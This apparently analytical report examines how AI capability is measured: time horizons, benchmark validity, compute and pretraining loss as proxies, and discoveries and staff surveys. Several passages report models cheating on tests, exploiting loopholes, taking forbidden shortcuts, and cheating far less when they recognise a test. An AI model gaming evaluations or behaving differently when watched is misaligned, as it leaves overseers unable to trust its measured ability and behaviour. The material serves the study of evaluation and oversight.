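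The harder tasks restored some range, but mainly for work that a computer can score. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may soon be out of date. Still, they show that a horizon of 27 hours describes one kind of work and does not mean that a model can take over any job of that length.

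High reliability is even harder to measure. A company that wants to leave a model unattended may care about the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, called its 99% time horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

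### Scores that mean something else

A benchmark with plenty of range can still mislead if its scores don't track the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for this problem, which social scientists call a lack of construct validity. They found recurring weaknesses in the benchmarks' definitions of abilities, choice of tasks and scoring. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published differences between models may be noise.

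Software benchmarks show how scoring can go wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real faults from public software projects and counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes by recent AI agents. Like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, the test result shows only one step towards the outcome.

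If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing changes, every score would be double what it should be, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could be wrong if the rejected share varied between models. Suppose one model passes the tests on 80% of the tasks and another on 70%, but maintainers would accept 40% of the first model's passing changes and 60% of the second's. The second model would then produce usable repairs for 42% of the tasks and the first for only 32%, despite the first model's higher score. METR warns against reading too much into the rejections, since the agents might do better with more prompting or with comments from a reviewer.

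Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR's tasks more broadly. Because the tasks must be scored automatically, they leave out most open-ended choices. They also involve no other people or agents, seldom limit the resources a model can use, and rarely punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, because the limitations affect old and new models alike and so don't explain the difference between a one-hour horizon and a 27-hour one. But they undermine any claim that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of an employee's work. METR concedes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human jobs that last for months require collaboration.

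Models can also produce false readings by cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested.

| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours |
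| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |
| Discard them | Too uncertain to use |

All three ways of handling the runs in which a model cheated are unsatisfactory. Counting them as failures may make the estimated horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and probably also left too few failures to fit the curve reliably. Discarding them removed some of the most informative tasks. METR did not regard any of the resulting figures as a robust measurement.

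GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that has tried to cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through hacking exercises that required them to find hidden strings of text. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried forbidden shortcuts, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Those rates are minimums, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models did not help much, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. A run in which a model cheats overstates its ability, but still shows how it behaves when a shortcut is available.

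### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Awareness biases a test result only if it changes the model's behavior.

Models now often recognise that they are being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a November 2026 study that METR summarises, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The study found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a honeypot, a temptation planted to see whether the model would give in. A model with this skill could show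 its full ability in capability tests and its best behaviour in alignment tests. However, the study compared tests only with other tests, so it is only indirect evidence that models can tell a test from real work.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from AISI's work, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It covers only that test, and it doesn't measure how often the model decided that it was being evaluated or how often it then acted differently.

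Interpreting the figure also requires the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same question in 96% of its real tasks, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests could still be typical. If it did so in 5% of real tasks, the suspicion would be about 19 times as likely in a test, and the model could use it to behave differently there, much as Volkswagen's software did when it detected signs of an emissions test.

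Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect by having an AI judge score transcripts of automated audits, using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected the model's sense of being in a test with a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic does say that the more frequent suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

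In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the size of the effect in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task offered a forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the instructions began with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

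| Model | Took the shortcut, no label | Took the shortcut, labelled as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An examiner who used only the labelled version would have underestimated cheating by the newer model, Fable 5.2, about fivefold. The model also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a temptation. This pattern is consistent with a model that behaves well mainly where it recognises a trap. The evidence is thin, because the labelled comparison used one environment and the ordinary task was a single example, and peralice calls the work tentative.

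Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One possible reason is that a model may try to get around a warning it thinks is part of a puzzle.

Volkswagen's software always made the result look better, but an AI model's guess about a test can make it behave better or worse, so examiners cannot correct for this by assuming that every result is too good. The tests in OpenAI's study were still of some use, because models that scored better in them tended to behave better in real use. Where a behavioural test no longer predicts even that much, examiners can first try to make it harder to recognise, and other evidence may be able to fill the gap.

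### What better tests cost

AISI has shown that more realistic tests are possible. It used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this simulation than in Petri alone. OpenAI cautions that such gains are temporary, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

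Harder tests are possible, but they can take months to build. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168.

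The test therefore went from the bottom of its scale to the top within a few releases. It did record a large change, and AISI treats the result as a minimum for what the newer models can do. GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved every run it finished, but it took longer and cost more. Time and cost can therefore still distinguish two models with the same pass rate, and recording them adds almost nothing to the price of a test.

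Human time is the larger expense for tests like METR's. If one expert attempted each of 300 eight-hour tasks once, the work would take 2,400 hours. If each task took a month, or about 160 hours, the work would take 48,000 hours, roughly 27 years of full-time work for one person. Examiners can estimate the human times instead, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but the time horizon is then only as accurate as the estimates. Models might eventually write the tests themselves, although METR's staff have not yet seen a model write a useful one.

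The pace of AI progress may limit test-building more than money does. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows to about 2.6 times its length during five months spent building a test. Hacking ability may not grow at the same rate as the software skills METR measures, but if it does, a test twice as hard as today's models can manage will be out of date before its builders finish it.

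## Can training compute and pretraining loss stand in for capability tests?

Training compute and pretraining loss both describe a model without requiring a new test. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, and outsiders can estimate it from the data centers where the training happens. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and the developer can record it before the later training that turns the model into a product. Neither measures ability, so each is useful only if its relation to ability is known and stable.

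### Estimating compute from outside

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A data centre that performs a great many of them is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity its computers use turns into heat that must be removed from the building. Satellite images show the cooling equipment and the substation that brings in the power.

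In a hypothetical case, the images show 100 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. If a fifth of them are spares, the rest can cool computers drawing about 120 megawatts. The substation supplies 150 megawatts, and if cooling and other overheads use a fifth of that, 120 megawatts are also left for the computers.

Suppose the building contains Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip introduced in 2022. With its share of the server and network, each uses about 1.5 kilowatts. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Then

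chips = 120 megawatts / 1.5 kilowatts = 80,000

speed = 80,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

compute in 90 days = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Newer chips do more operations per watt, so an analyst who misidentifies the generation could be wrong by a factor of two. How the company used the chips is even less certain. If it used a quarter of them for the training run and the rest to serve customers, the run used only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Power readings over time can help, since customer demand tends to follow waking hours while a training run continues through the night. But past work leaves no visible record in the building, as it does in the graphite of a plutonium reactor.

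The difference between those two figures could matter in law, because a model trained in the same building could have fallen above or below 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to define the models that trigger safety duties.

### More ability from the same compute

Even a perfect estimate of compute would be a poor guide to ability. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. These lower-compute models included some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need.

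Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability tests, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. After three years, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match a run with the old methods that was 27 times as large, or 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An analyst who estimated compute by counting a data center's chillers would not detect this improvement.

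Outsiders cannot easily correct for this by measuring the savings in small experiments, because many improvements help more at larger scales (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient.

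Developers also moved effort away from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how they made cheaper gains by training existing models to reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world were largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

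Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover more models but would not make compute a better measure of what they can do. Compute still limits how many experiments a company can run, so the size of its data centres may be a better guide to the speed of its research than to the capabilities of any one model.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains that training compute does not, because it depends on how well the model has learned, regardless of how much compute training used. As the model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

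If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens that followed, then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) / 4 = 1.15.

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is 3.2, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 would have a loss of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.9.

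The test text has to be new to the model, or memorization will look like good prediction. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an earlier OpenAI model, includes remarks from OpenAI staff that this code works so well as a test because they know it is not in circulation.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He links particular loss values to particular abilities.

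| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

The probabilities in the middle column are geometric means, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms. The changes in prediction were small compared with the changes in what the models could do.

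Pachocki favours loss because it has stayed informative, while the benchmarks that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4. Loss might also give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

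He concedes four difficulties. Developers use different training data and different test sets, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains made outside pretraining, especially from step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows how low it can go, only that it can't reach zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

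Pretraining losses are hard to compare partly because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 1,000 for each. If one model splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.11. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Microsoft avoided it by using the same tokens as OpenAI and, with permission, the same test set. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers do not have access to a rival's private code, so a shared limit on loss would need a shared test set that all of them could keep out of their training data.

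### Why the curve bent in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The estimate is imprecise, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

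Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. To a good approximation,

loss = E + A / C^α,

where C is the compute, E is the floor, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. An acceleration means that compute or efficiency began to grow much faster, or that something is wrong with the measurement.

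The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but that alone would not bend the curve, since every model is tested on the same text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, but this is an unlikely cause because the change came with GPT-4o in 2024, long before the bend. A change in the training data is more plausible. If OpenAI began training its models on much more code, or on code closer in style to its own, their loss on OpenAI's code would fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI already warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose would test this explanation.

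The bend could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and the bend falls at almost the same time. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

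Anthropic's losses give some support to an explanation specific to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to Pachocki. The units differ from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The figures in 机器之心 show a much gentler bend than OpenAI's, although it describes a steep drop in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Its best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, which is a fall of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Seven months is a short period for estimating a slope, but a sevenfold acceleration across the whole industry should have been visible in Anthropic's losses.

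The explanation affects how soon OpenAI might reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

| Assumed fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.06, the average since GPT-3.5 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

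If the bend came from a backlog, the average rate is probably a better guide than the recent one, because a company can only release a backlog once.

### Loss and ability since GPT-4

Pretraining loss was a poor proxy for the capabilities of OpenAI's models between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The loss hardly changed, while the models improved greatly. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions.

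Kaplan makes the comparison with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 both report the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

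Reinforcement learning changes a model's capabilities without acting through pretraining loss, which Prentice's definition of a surrogate endpoint rules out. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but not an upper one, and even the lower bound assumes that the developer does the later training competently.

The relation between loss and ability has also changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public version of the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss fell several times faster, but METR found no acceleration of that size in the index. A model fitted to predict ability from loss in either period would have made bad predictions in the other.

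The speed-up in 2024 may have been narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Pretraining loss may therefore have missed a smaller amount of general progress than the index implies, but it still missed a great deal of useful ability.

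### How a limit would change the measurement

A developer near a limit on loss would want a higher loss, which makes this an unusual case of Goodhart's law. Kaplan argues that raising the loss would be easy. The developer could change how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, falls at the end of pretraining. It could also add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model had rarely seen. Later training could then restore the lost performance. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a high one would do the developer almost no commercial harm. To get a low score on a capability index, however, the developer would have to make a worse product or report a false score. The Fukushima subcontractor's lead covers also kept a reading from triggering a limit, in that case by lowering it.

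Outside auditors could prevent some of this by choosing the text and its format themselves. They would find it harder to show that a developer chose an unusual training schedule to raise the loss, since developers also change schedules for ordinary reasons.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training together, misaligned behaviour was rarer or milder in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test. Pachocki has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss will be harder to audit. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their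 reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability scores taken once all training is finished and tests of whether a model can evade its monitors. That makes sense given the history since GPT-4. A sudden fall in loss would be a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but a model with steady loss would still need the usual tests.

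### Scales without equal intervals

Capability scores share a weakness with loss. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI ability has equal intervals. On a thermometer, a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A student who scores 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but not 50% better, and the gap in ability between them may not equal the gap between students who score 4 and 2.

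Loss measures exactly how well a model predicts, which is not the same as measuring its ability. Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but does not rise or fall in step with it. A fall in loss is hard to interpret partly because the floor, the lowest achievable loss, is unknown. OpenAI's reduction from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, and nearly half if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in intelligence as the loss approaches its floor.

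The capability index gets its intervals from an assumption. It models a score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. A different curve could fit the same scores about as well and give different distances. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, Lewis notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

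A model with a lower loss or a higher index than another is still likely to be better, other things being equal. But claims about pace require a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in ability. The sevenfold acceleration was measured in loss on OpenAI's code, so it does not show that ability grew seven times as fast, or even that its growth accelerated.

Agreement between two measures only partly solves the problem. Lewis points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they design them could make both the capability index and the time horizon appear to accelerate in 2024. The two measures would then share a source of error, just as both estimates in Michigan relied on the same reactor model.

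### No theory from loss to ability

The forward model for isotope ratios comes from physics. Researchers calculated the caesium ratios in the Fukushima cores from measured nuclear data, and others could then check the results against soil measurements.

Only half of such a forward model exists for loss. Developers can often predict a large model's loss from smaller training runs, but no theory predicts which abilities will appear at that loss. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online discussion from when GPT-3 was still a central example, includes the objection that, on an older test set, nothing obvious about a loss of 0.80 makes a model useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Pachocki agrees that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss values.

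Researchers can still use data to fit a relation between pretraining loss and task scores. Several groups have found that scores on particular tasks follow loss more steadily than they follow model size. But researchers have to recheck the relation whenever developers change the training that follows pretraining, and it gives little guidance about scores at losses no model has reached.

In his essay, Pachocki also matches abilities to losses after the fact, which calibrates the proxy without validating it. He names no particular ability in his forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so almost any impressive result would fit it. A developer could test whether loss predicts ability by listing, before pretraining begins, the tasks a model should and should not be able to do at a loss of 0.70 after a fixed amount of later training. An outside body could hold the list until the model was ready, which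 would make the test blind, like the plutonium trial at Trawsfynydd.

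## What do discoveries, staff reports and work records show about AI capability?

AI models also leave evidence of their ability outside tests and training records. Security researchers use them to find flaws in software, mathematicians use them to prove theorems, and AI companies use them to write code for the next model. This evidence has no fixed upper limit, and a software flaw is real whether or not the model that found it treated the task as a test. But the amount of evidence also depends on factors other than ability, especially how much time and money people spend using the models.

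### Flaws found in software

Suppose security researchers spend $1 million one year and find 100 flaws, then spend $5 million the next year and find 400. The count quadrupled, but they found fewer flaws per million dollars, so the rise isn't evidence that their tools improved.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, looks for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

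| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, 5 August | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Discoveries credited to AI account for most of the increase for cURL and OpenSSL but only a small part of it for Firefox and Microsoft. Either people working on Firefox and Microsoft software used AI without saying so, or something else caused the increase.

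More trivial flaws would also raise the count. Cunningham and Rush found that counts of severe vulnerabilities generally accelerated less than counts of minor ones. cURL was an exception. Its flaws above the lowest severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Harm has grown more slowly than discovery. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of vulnerabilities attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while known vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after its disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

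### Open problems in mathematics

The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month. Paper counts reflect writing as much as discovery, so Cunningham and Rush also counted solutions to problems on five lists that mathematicians had published earlier. They found three AI-assisted results from 2026, one of which settled only half of a problem, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

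A much longer list, of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, does not reliably show when each problem was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. When METR dated the solutions by publication year instead, it found that the rate had already risen in 2024, and it could not explain the rise.

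Much stronger evidence came in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model attempted about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per result, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. The success rate was about 9%, though any such rate depends on which problems the company chooses, and OpenAI had earlier reported 45%. The vulnerability counts have no such record of attempts and costs.

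OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of the problems. According to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which keeps obscure problems from inflating the count. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The great effort AI companies put into famous problems is unlikely to explain this alone, because mathematicians had already worked on many of them for decades.

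djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. The agreement adds little, because djbinder's six months include that release.

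In November an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind such a proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

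### Why optimisation looked flat

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven records of optimisation, the search for more efficient methods. For example, the chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but earlier improvements had been about as large.

Some of these records could hardly have shown an acceleration. The latest figure for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, was from 2025, and nobody had improved the record for compressing a standard Wikipedia file since October 2023.

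The record for multiplying matrices, large grids of numbers, changed soon after METR's analysis. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n grids grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper limit on ω. Between 2010 and 2024 they reduced it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. One of OpenAI's October results reduced it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. However, thezvi reports that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

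Cunningham and Rush suggest four reasons why discovery might have accelerated more in some fields than in others:

- **Spending:** people may have paid for more AI searches in some fields. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- **Difficulty:** AI may be better, relative to people, at some kinds of problem.
- **Secrecy:** companies may keep valuable discoveries to themselves.
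- **Data quality:** some records may be too patchy to show a change.

Secrecy is especially plausible for AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that improved the efficiency of the company's text generation by more than 15%. Anthropic restricted the help that Claude Fable 5 gave with building frontier models. Public records of AI training methods could therefore show no increase while progress inside the companies sped up. Researchers could separate the effects of spending and difficulty by giving one model the same budget for a sample of problems in each field.

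### A safety argument based on 16 employees

Employees who use a model every day may notice abilities that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic relied on their judgment in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

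The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 40% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

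The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant but did not contact those who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could correct only answers that were too high. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

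METR judged the survey inadequate but accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work. The model had also been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The lack of reports is informative because a great many people were using the model and such automation would have been hard to miss.

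METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing the researchers. To detect this, a company has to measure how much faster its staff work with AI, and the staff may not be able to judge that themselves.

### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

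METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the results.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

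A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, for a total of 270 of the 1,000 hours, or 27%. If the developer withholds those 40 tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this effect. The average time saving was 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the withheld tasks would have gained more than average. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but cannot say by how much.

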